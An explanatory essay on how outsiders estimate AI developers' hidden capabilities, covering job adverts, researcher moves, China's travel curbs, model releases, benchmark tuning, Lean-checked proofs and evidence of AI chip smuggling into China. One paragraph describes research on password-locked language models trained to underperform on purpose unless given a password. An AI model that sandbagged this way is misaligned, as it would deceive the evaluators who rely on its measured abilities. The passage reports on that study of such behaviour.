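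New graduates are less conspicuous because they have no earlier career for outsiders to follow. About 100 of them work on taking apart and copying components for the Chinese lithography project. Chinese AI labs depend on young staff more than American ones do. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese labs asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at American labs, and that campus recruitment made up nearly a fifth of the Chinese labs' engineering openings. China could therefore staff a secret programme through its universities more easily than the United States could, but it would need enough experienced people to train the graduates.

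### Can a company take an advert back?

Once outsiders have copied an advert, deleting it no longer hides it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job openings, updated daily. Anyone can compare copies from two days to see which adverts have gone. If all of OpenAI's chip openings vanished overnight while its other listings stayed up, the archive would show that they had been deleted and what they had said.

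The reason for the deletion would still be unclear, because the company might have filled the jobs, cancelled the project or decided to hide it. An analyst could look for other signs of the project, such as supplier contracts or new arrivals on the team. These would continue if the company were hiding the project and stop if it had cancelled it.

Archives mainly help identify companies that start hiding something after they have begun to advertise, and they don't contain adverts that were never posted. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* has the same limitation, because its figures exclude jobs that employers don't advertise online. Epoch's daily archive also covers only two American companies, and its Chinese study uses adverts from a single month.

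### How many adverts are for jobs that nobody will get?

Job adverts are very cheap to fake. One American business owner needed only one worker but paid the recruitment site ZipRecruiter $400 a month for three adverts, so the other two cost her nothing extra. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (Ng, 2024) cites her case to explain the spread of "ghost jobs", which employers advertise with no vacancy to fill now or soon.

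Ng collected about 269,000 English-language reviews in which applicants described their interviews at roughly 1,200 companies. A language model labelled some of the reviews by whether they suggested a ghost job, and Ng trained a smaller model on those labels to sort the rest. Up to 21% of the jobs looked like ghost jobs, but this figure is uncertain because Ng couldn't confirm with employers whether any particular job was real, and rejected applicants may misjudge why they failed.

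Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software, found that employers never fill 18 to 22% of the jobs they advertise in a given quarter, according to JobMentis' *Ghost jobs* (2026). *‘Ghost Job’ Postings Could Be the Reason You’re Not Getting Hired* (Shibu, 2025) reports an analysis of American labour statistics in which nearly a third of openings led to no hire. Ng also quotes the chief economist of the analytics firm Revelio Labs, who put the share of adverts without a hire at one in five in 2018 and one in two in 2024. These figures include jobs that employers tried to fill but couldn't. SHRM, an American association for human-resources staff, adds that some adverts stay up because nobody remembers to remove them. But 40% of employers in a survey cited by the ABA Journal's *Help wanted* admitted posting jobs in 2024 that they had no intention of filling.

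Ng found that ghost jobs were most common in specialised industries and larger firms, a description that fits the leading AI companies. If his 21% rate applied to OpenAI's 21 custom-chip openings, four or five of them would be ghost jobs. The count would then be a poor guide to the team's size, but outsiders would still be right that OpenAI was working on chips.

Deliberate bluffing is a bigger problem, because a bluffer can choose how many adverts to post. Ng notes that a high vacancy rate may suggest to shareholders that a company is thriving. States can also mass-produce misleading adverts. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports that the security services of five English-speaking countries warned that Chinese military intelligence was using thousands of online adverts, with officers posing as recruiters for front companies. Those officers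 wanted to recruit informants, but a bluffer could use the same method to fake a research programme.

Applicants are the best check on fake job adverts, provided that someone applies. Specialists who do will notice that the interviewer can't discuss the work, or that nobody gets hired, and some of them will complain in public. Ng's whole dataset consists of such accounts.

### Following named people

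When a well-known researcher changes jobs, outsiders learn that a lab has actually hired someone it wanted. This is hard to fake because the researcher has to agree, the former employer knows whether they have left, and colleagues at both places can contradict a false story. A bluffing lab with enough money can hire famous researchers for show, but it then employs people who could do the work.

Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) lists 33 moves by 31 researchers among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab between January 2025 and late August 2026. Meta hired a wave of researchers from OpenAI in mid-2025. A year later, more of the moves were to Anthropic and back to OpenAI. An AI system compiled the list from public sources, so individual entries need checking and unannounced moves are missing.

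Thirty-three moves in 20 months is a small sample from companies that employ thousands of people. The list also over-represents researchers famous enough to make the news. It is better evidence of where leading researchers want to work than of which lab has the best model. The two are probably related, since researchers know more about unreleased models than outsiders do.

Staff moves are easier to suppress than to fake. The Shenzhen laboratory hid its hires by using aliases and by recruiting retired engineers whose departure from ASML looked normal. Lin Nan could be traced through his patents because he kept using his own name.

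### China's limits on travel

China has begun to restrict its AI specialists' travel. In March 2026 it barred two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that Meta had bought for $2 billion, from leaving the country, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Beijing later made Meta undo the purchase. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers were asking top researchers to hand over their passports.

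Formal rules followed on 15 September, allowing China to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger its industrial or technological security. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

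Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement had spread to some specialists' families. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), which relays the report, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need permission even for short trips. The requirement isn't a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone on the list. Officials plan to add more people over time.

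The limits make it harder for foreign companies to recruit these specialists and for foreign researchers to learn from them informally at conferences. They also give the specialists' relatives a reason to keep quiet. However, officials have to tell people that they need permission, so more people learn of the rules each time they are extended. Bloomberg's reports came from people familiar with the restrictions.

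China had long restricted nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, so adding private AI engineers suggests that Beijing now considers their knowledge similarly valuable. That doesn't mean the engineers have made a secret breakthrough, because a government whose labs were behind would also want to stop their best people from leaving. Bloomberg describes the measures as part of an effort to catch up with the United States.

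Outsiders can identify the most important researchers by seeing who stops attending foreign conferences, as long as only a few people have stopped. As more people stay away for the same reason, one person's absence will reveal less about their work.

The travel limits may also drive away some of the people China wants to keep. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям зі штучного* (2026) relays Bloomberg's conclusion that specialists with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Those who leave will appear on the staff lists of foreign universities and companies, where Beijing can't remove their names.

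## What does a released model prove, and what does it leave out?

Outsiders can learn what a developer is working on from its papers, adverts and staff lists. Once the developer releases a model, outsiders can test it directly. If the model solves hard problems that nobody could have prepared it for, the developer has a model at least that capable.

A released model doesn't put an upper limit on its developer's capability. The developer may have a better model that it hasn't released, and the released model may be able to do more than testers managed to get out of it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. Anyone testing without the password would have seen only the weak performance, but further training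 on a few good worked answers was often enough to bring back the hidden ability. Outsiders can do this only if they can retrain the model, so the minimum capability they can establish depends on the kind of access they have.

### Downloads, interfaces and demonstrations

An open-weight model proves the most. Outsiders can run it on their own machines, disconnected from the internet, so they know no hidden staff or second model is helping. They can repeat a test as often as they like, retrain the model to look for hidden skills, and count its parameters. The developer can't take the model back once other people have copies.

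The largest open-weight models are expensive to check, however. *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group, reports that the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, and that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so a tester needs 35 H100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, just to load it. Many universities would have to rent that many. The parameters also don't show how many tokens the model was trained on, so outsiders can't work out its training compute by the method that worked for DeepSeek-V3.

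With a public interface, outsiders send questions to the developer's computers and get answers. They can still choose the questions, and if thousands of good answers arrive within seconds, people can't be writing them. But the testers can't see which model is answering. The developer could switch models overnight or forward the questions to another company. The developer also receives every question, so a secret test is no longer secret once someone uses it.

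A company's own demonstration proves the least, because the company chooses the tasks and decides which attempts to publish. Outsiders see the output, but they don't learn how often the model failed or how much its makers helped unless the company tells them.

### What does it cost to hold a model back?

A company that withholds a model loses revenue and some prestige, but the model works as well as before, and the company's staff can still use it to write code or do research.

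In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, to help them secure their software. The company said the model was too good at hacking for general release. Outsiders therefore had to rely on Anthropic and the few others with access for evidence of what it could do. The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model and reported that it was the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

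Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use on 9 June. So for about two months, tests of Anthropic's public models understated what the company had. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic announced the Preview, which a company trying to hide its capabilities would not have done.

Safeguards can also reduce how much capability a released model demonstrates. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos. A test of Fable's hacking skills therefore largely measures the safeguards. Its results in mathematics or ordinary programming should be a better guide to the underlying model.

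Governments can also take a model out of public view. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

OpenAI has shown what some of its models can do before releasing them. In August 2026 it published ten mathematical results from an internal version of Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra about five weeks later, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). A month after that, it published 722 mathematics manuscripts, and Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI maths release* that they came from an unreleased model. If OpenAI had not published the manuscripts, someone who tested every model on sale would have found no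 sign of what this one could do.

One thing Chinese developers lose by withholding a model is outside help. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how open release brings users, whose work contributes to the next version and attracts more users. By March 2026, outsiders had built over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, adds that Chinese developers hope to make money by selling cloud and support services to companies that build on their models. A start-up might not survive without these benefits, but a government could compensate it. Withholding also does more damage over time, because customers lose interest in the model once a rival sells something as good.

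### Are American labs further ahead than they look?

In January 2026 Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), warned against using published models to compare Chinese and American AI. He said that Chinese companies had released many of their best systems while American companies kept many systems private, and concluded that the gap between the countries might be widening (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026).

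A little algebra shows when he would be right. Suppose American developers reach a given level of capability *G* months before Chinese ones. The Americans then hold their models back for *a* months and the Chinese hold theirs back for *c* months. Outsiders comparing release dates will see a gap of

*P* = *G* + *c* − *a*

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* puts the average gap since 2023 at about seven months. If American developers held their models back for two months and Chinese developers released theirs at once, the real gap would be nine months. The real gap could widen while the visible one stayed the same only if American companies began holding models back for longer, or Chinese companies for less time. Tang, like other outsiders, couldn't see the unreleased American models, so his warning was a reasonable guess.

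By the same formula, China would appear to fall further behind if it began withholding its models, even if it lost no capability. With a real gap of nine months and an American delay of two months, a new Chinese delay of five months would raise the visible gap from seven months to 12.

### Did Beijing limit foreign access?

In July 2026 such a delay looked possible. Three people told Reuters that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to The Straits Times, the talks covered both closed and open-weight models, and the officials hadn't settled on the scope. Chinese legal experts had already proposed in May that the most sensitive models should stay in China or not be released.

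Beijing's draft rules are milder. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover a restricted model running on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface. Outsiders could therefore still test a restricted model if its developer chose to offer it.

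The draft also makes allowances for open-weight models. It exempts technology that is already public, and the state news agency Xinhua reports that new open-source releases would get automatic licences. According to the Russian technology site SecurityLab, some controls apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters. A successor to Kimi K3 could fall under them.

Developers already have to register exports of the listed technologies and state the recipient, country, intended use and expected price, under a notice from the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026). On 22 October, an account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared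 by early December. For now Beijing has advance notice of exports and a legal basis for stopping some of them, but it hasn't stopped foreign testers from using China's best models.

### Passing off another company's model

The easiest way to fake a good model is to relabel someone else's. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the American start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open-source model. He said he had made it by retraining Meta's Llama 3.1. People who downloaded it couldn't reproduce its test scores. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some of them access to a private interface, where the model did better.

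Users soon reported signs that the interface was forwarding their questions to Anthropic's Claude, including replies in which the model called itself Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data and hosted the interface, denied using anyone else's model. He admitted that a bug in his testing code had inflated some of the scores.

The download exposed the false scores within days, whatever was behind the interface. An evaluator who suspects a substitution should therefore ask for the parameters and run them independently. If the developer refuses, the evaluator can look for traits that are hard to disguise. For example, different companies' models usually divide text into tokens differently, so a reply cut off after ten tokens will tend to stop at a different place. A bluffing developer would find this harder to hide than the name "Claude", which is easy to filter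 out.

### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. Companies often distill their own models legitimately, but in February 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all described large-scale attempts to copy theirs. Just Security reports Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million.

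The copied skills are real, so the floor on the model's capability still holds. But outsiders may overrate its developer's ability to make further progress alone. Just Security concedes that the benefit of a copying campaign is hard to measure from outside.

If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. The copied answers could not have replaced pretraining, so the Chinese companies still needed their own chips and engineers. The answers could have helped much more in later training, where a small number of well-reasoned examples can teach a model a lot. DeepSeek used Claude to grade its own model's answers, while Moonshot concentrated on the use of software tools.

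Examining a finished model can't reliably show which skills were copied from a rival's model and which were developed independently. It also can't confirm that R1 cost $6 million to train, as reported. The best evidence of copying is in the rival's records of accounts and requests. These records are incomplete because the companies that resold access mixed copying with unrelated traffic and replaced banned accounts within hours. The accusers also have a commercial interest in blaming copying for their competitors' success, and Just Security's article argues for sanctions.

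New tasks can still help, because if a model solves problems that no rival's model could solve at the time, its developer didn't copy the solutions from a rival. Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which suggests that Moonshot can do more than imitate that model. But K3 ranked below Fable 5, and a developer can combine answers from several rivals, so the ranking doesn't rule out copying.

### Tuning a model to the test

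Developers can inflate benchmark scores deliberately, by training on the questions, or accidentally, because questions and answers from popular tests circulate online and end up in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), matching the style and difficulty of a well-known public set, and gave both sets to the same models. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

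In April 2025, Meta entered a special chat version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That version ranked second. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd. The voters had judged the answers honestly, but they were judging a different model from the one Meta had released.

To expose both kinds of tuning, evaluators have to write their own tasks, keep them private and test the same model that users get. Government evaluators have the resources to do this. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with American ones, partly on its own benchmarks. It ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. The best American model scored higher on almost every benchmark. An American agency has an interest in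 that result, but anyone with enough chips can repeat the public tests on the same model files.

### Staged displays

On Soviet Aviation Day in July 1955, ten new M-4 bombers flew past the reviewing stand in Moscow. According to the usual account, they circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so foreign observers counted 28. American intelligence then forecast a fleet of several hundred long-range bombers by 1960, but the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 that year. U-2 spy planes, which began photographing Soviet airfields in 1956, helped correct the estimates.

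The bombers were real and could fly, but the observers wrongly treated a display their rival had arranged as a fair sample of its air force. AI companies can arrange displays too. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to talk about objects as a person moved them around. Google had given the model still images and written prompts, and added the voice afterwards.

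U-2 cameras were useful because they photographed airfields the Soviet government had not prepared for show. An AI tester can similarly choose the task, watch the model attempt it and ask for several repeats. If the company won't allow this, it should at least disclose how many attempts it made. OpenAI did so for its October manuscripts. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and arranged the results into 372 groups. That is a success rate of roughly 9%, counting partial progress. If OpenAI had published only the successes, outsiders couldn't have known whether the model solves one problem in eleven or nearly all of them.

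### Can anyone counterfeit a mathematical proof?

A mathematical proof is an unusual display of capability because it can be very hard to find and easy to check. This is especially true of proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to follow the argument or trust whoever wrote it.

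The reader still has to check that the code states the right theorem. An author could prove an easier statement, define a word in an unusual way or add an assumption. About 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes the post's finding that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, OpenAI presents paper 194 as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

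Lean has also had a bug that could have made it accept a false proof, so the kernel isn't infallible. But a bluffer would have to find such a bug first and hope that nobody reran the proof after the fix. Errors in ordinary papers are harder to rule out. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three papers had Lean code.

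A correct proof may also have been published before. In October 2025 OpenAI said that its model had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts how Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main list of those problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Lean would have accepted those proofs, since its kernel checks only whether an argument is valid. It took someone who knew the literature to see that they weren't new. In May 2026, Bloom was among the mathematicians who verified that an unreleased OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a question Erdős posed in 1946.

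Unpublished problems avoid this difficulty. For a challenge called First Proof, eleven leading mathematicians set ten problems from their own research, whose solutions had never appeared online, and allowed a week to solve them. OpenAI first claimed that an internal model had solved six, but eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that it probably solved at least five. Because the mathematicians chose the problems, OpenAI couldn't select ones that suited its model. But these were ordinary written proofs, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it was hard to tell whether they were correct without expert review.

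OpenAI also ran the model itself, so the mathematicians couldn't see what its staff contributed during the week. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show this either, because the kernel checks it the same way whether a person, a model or both found it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that finding the company's August solutions took tokens worth about $2,000. It says that people then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and that the model wrote the Lean proofs. Outsiders can rerun those proofs, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of the cost and of who did what.

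A well-funded lab could fake a single result by hiring a brilliant mathematician to prove a theorem and crediting the proof to a model. Faking results for 372 sets of problems in fields from geometry to computer science would be much harder, because the lab would need specialists in each field who could solve problems that had defeated their colleagues and would give up the credit. The October manuscripts are therefore strong evidence that OpenAI has a very capable unreleased model, although nobody outside the company can say how much help it had with any one proof.

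## Can chip purchases be hidden from trade records?

Trade records can help show how many chips a developer owns, which a released model doesn't, because nearly all developers have to import their chips. TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. An assembler then builds them into servers, and they cross at least one more border on the way to a data centre. At each border someone files a declaration, often with a government that has no reason to protect the buyer.

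### How customs offices record a shipment

When servers leave a country, the exporter declares their type, quantity, value and destination. The importer files a matching declaration on arrival. Both declarations give the goods a product code, and customs offices publish monthly totals by code and trading partner. The individual declarations usually stay confidential, though in some countries data firms sell shipment records.

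Almost every country takes the first six digits of its trade codes from the Harmonized System, which has no separate code for AI chips. Code 8542.31 covers processors and controllers of every kind, including those in washing machines. Analysts use 8471.80 as a stand-in for AI servers, but it also covers many other computer units. World Trade Atlas, which groups trade data by these codes, warns that they can't separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs.

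Import totals for a single trade code can therefore be misleading. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* lists Hong Kong as the largest importer under the processor code in 2023, with $61.2 billion, while the United States imported only $14.8 billion, or 4.9% of the world total. Yet Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Hong Kong re-exports many of its chips, and American companies receive many of their AI chips inside finished servers, which have a different code.

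A shipment's price can reveal more than its customs code. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers containing AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur airport, awaiting re-export as ordinary computer components. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) puts their value at about $13 million, or $180,000 each, which is many times the price of an ordinary server. A smuggler can declare a lower value, but a bank may then have a record of a payment far larger than the invoice. In October officers stopped another $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Officers can detect a false description like this by opening the box.

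Chip companies also report their sales revenue in their accounts, which are separate from trade records. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates how many AI chips AMD and Nvidia have sold by dividing revenue by price. AMD, for example, told investors that it earned more than $5 billion from AI chips in 2024. If they were all MI300Xs, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, AMD would have sold between 330,000 and 500,000. The calculation doesn't show where the chips went, but it includes those that smugglers later diverted.

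### Comparing two governments' books

Customs offices in the exporting and importing countries both record the same trade. If Malaysia ships $1 billion of servers to China, Malaysia should record about $1 billion of exports and China about $1 billion of imports. Analysts call these records mirror statistics. Anyone trying to hide the shipment completely would have to falsify or withhold both governments' records, and they usually control only one.

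The Council on Foreign Relations argues that a persistent gap between two countries' records of their trade with each other is direct evidence of misreporting. Analysts can usually tell which side is misreporting, because the two countries' traders have different reasons to lie. The think-tank compared American and Chinese records to test whether Chinese exporters were inflating their sales to claim tax refunds. The two countries' totals for 2018 to 2024 differed by only 1.3%, but the gap changed during that period.

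*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares the two countries' records of their server trade. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Some of that gap could have innocent causes. Import values normally include freight and insurance, while export values don't. If those added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would rise only to $0.66 billion, closing very little of the gap. Servers that leave in December may also arrive in January, but over two years this delay can shift only a few weeks of trade.

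Other innocent causes could produce much larger gaps between two countries' records. China lists imports under the country where the goods were made, so if a Malaysian factory sells servers through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that trade through Hong Kong has long created gaps between American and Chinese figures. An exporter might also honestly describe a machine as computer parts when the importer calls it a server. Export figures often exclude goods that only pass through a free trade zone.

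An analyst could test these explanations. If Hong Kong is the cause, Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong should be large enough to fill the gap. If the two sides used different codes, the gap should shrink when the analyst compares totals for all computer equipment. Until someone rules out the innocent causes, analysts can say little more than that the figures are consistent with smuggling.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers, it would represent 140,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes a price of about $15,000 to $23,000 per H100-equivalent, as in the three largest smuggling cases that Epoch has collected. Several smaller cases had prices of $25,000 or more, which would put the number below 130,000. The two Malaysian seizures of 2026 came to about $25 million, less than 1% of the gap.

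### Why China's figures were the higher ones

Selling the smuggled chips is legal inside China, so importers had little reason to lie to Chinese customs. Their suppliers had more reason to lie in Malaysia, especially after July 2025, when the country began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips.

The gap is therefore visible partly because China published accurate figures. Beijing could hide it by withholding its import figure, much as it restricted foreign access to CNKI, and outsiders would have only Malaysia's $0.6 billion. So mirror statistics work well against smugglers, but less well when a government is helping them. Even then, Beijing couldn't add the missing exports to Malaysia's records, and a sudden blank in China's figures would attract attention.

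Without China's figures, outsiders could still use trade data from further up the supply chain. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese government data showing that Malaysia received $6.45 billion of GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, in the first four months of 2025. That is far more than China's recorded server imports from Malaysia over two years. But Malaysia has a large data-centre industry of its own, so many of those chips probably stayed there.

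It is hard to tell from Malaysia's own records how many imported AI chips later left the country. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips or make data centres name their end users. In November 2026, its trade ministry was still checking with customs whether any of the imported chips had left.

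### Estimating the smuggled total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025. It relies mainly on indictments and press investigations, so it is a fairly independent check on the customs figures. It separately estimates chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and chips on sale in China. These two estimates should roughly agree because smugglers both divert and resell the chips.

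The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the compute. The Super Micro case, an American prosecution over diverted servers, accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the case involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, accounts for 111,000.

Neither case is proven. Bloomberg reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says inspections by the US Commerce Department, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia found no violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia says it has debunked the claims. However, Teoh reports that the Malaysian ministry denies having cleared Megaspeed. The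 US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

Epoch therefore counts only part of the alleged smuggling. It assumes that 50% to 100% of the Super Micro servers and 0% to 100% of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips reached China. The middle of each range gives roughly 106,000 H100-equivalents from Super Micro, 55,000 from Megaspeed and 30,000 from everyone else. Epoch also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate overall, so it cuts the total by a fifth, to about 153,000.

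Epoch then allows for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, which would put the total at about 610,000. Epoch considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end). A 10% rate would imply a total of 1.5 million, and an 80% rate would imply 190,000. Epoch's full model randomly samples each uncertain number many times and gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

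The guess of a quarter comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch reasonably argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. But tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they usually miss by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, and nobody has done a similar audit for AI chips.

Epoch bases its resale estimate on the number of dealers and how many chips each sold. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. Epoch assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips that year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through dealers. As a rough example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000, and dividing by 0.82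 to include chips that bypassed dealers gives about 146,000. Epoch's combined estimate for 2024 is 169,000 chips.

Over both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch combines this with the diversion estimate, which it weights more heavily, to reach its headline median of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That blended range is narrower than either of the two ranges it combines, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. Five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence. As Epoch acknowledges, the black-market servers that the *Financial Times* found in China in 2025 may also include some of those in the Super Micro case. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the blended range suggests.

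Other analysts have reached similar totals. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. But ChinaTalk started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch's resale method comes from the same work. Because of this overlap, the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated separately.

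### Did the smugglers hide enough to matter?

The top of Epoch's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom, so the smugglers hid a lot, but they were less successful at hiding how much compute China has in total. Epoch's figures imply that China obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million, so the top of this range is less than twice the bottom. For comparison, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

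An outsider can therefore be fairly sure that smuggling didn't bring China level with the United States. Finding out who has the chips is much harder. A national total of 660,000 could mean many companies with a few thousand each or one laboratory with most of them, which would be very different threats. Analysts need other evidence to tell these cases apart, such as the buildings that house the chips.

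Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of Super Micro servers reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, but the indictment did not become public until March 2026, about ten months later. At the average price in Epoch's figures for the case, those servers amount to about 29,000 H100-equivalents. A developer that received all of them could have completed a 10²⁵-FLOP training run in about ten days, well before the indictment became public.

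### What procurement records add

Public buyers have to account for their spending, which can expose chips that importers got past customs. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip. The purchases were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

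C4ADS also used trade data to find 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, about 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. It treats any such records as a sign of a larger problem.

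Searching public tenders is useful because it can identify buyers. A university that wants to hide a purchase can leave the chip's name out of the tender, but then suppliers may not know what to offer. The Chinese government could exempt sensitive purchases from publication, but that would make corruption easier. Even without these changes, tenders reveal little about the leading private AI companies, which don't have to publish them.

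### Faking where the servers are

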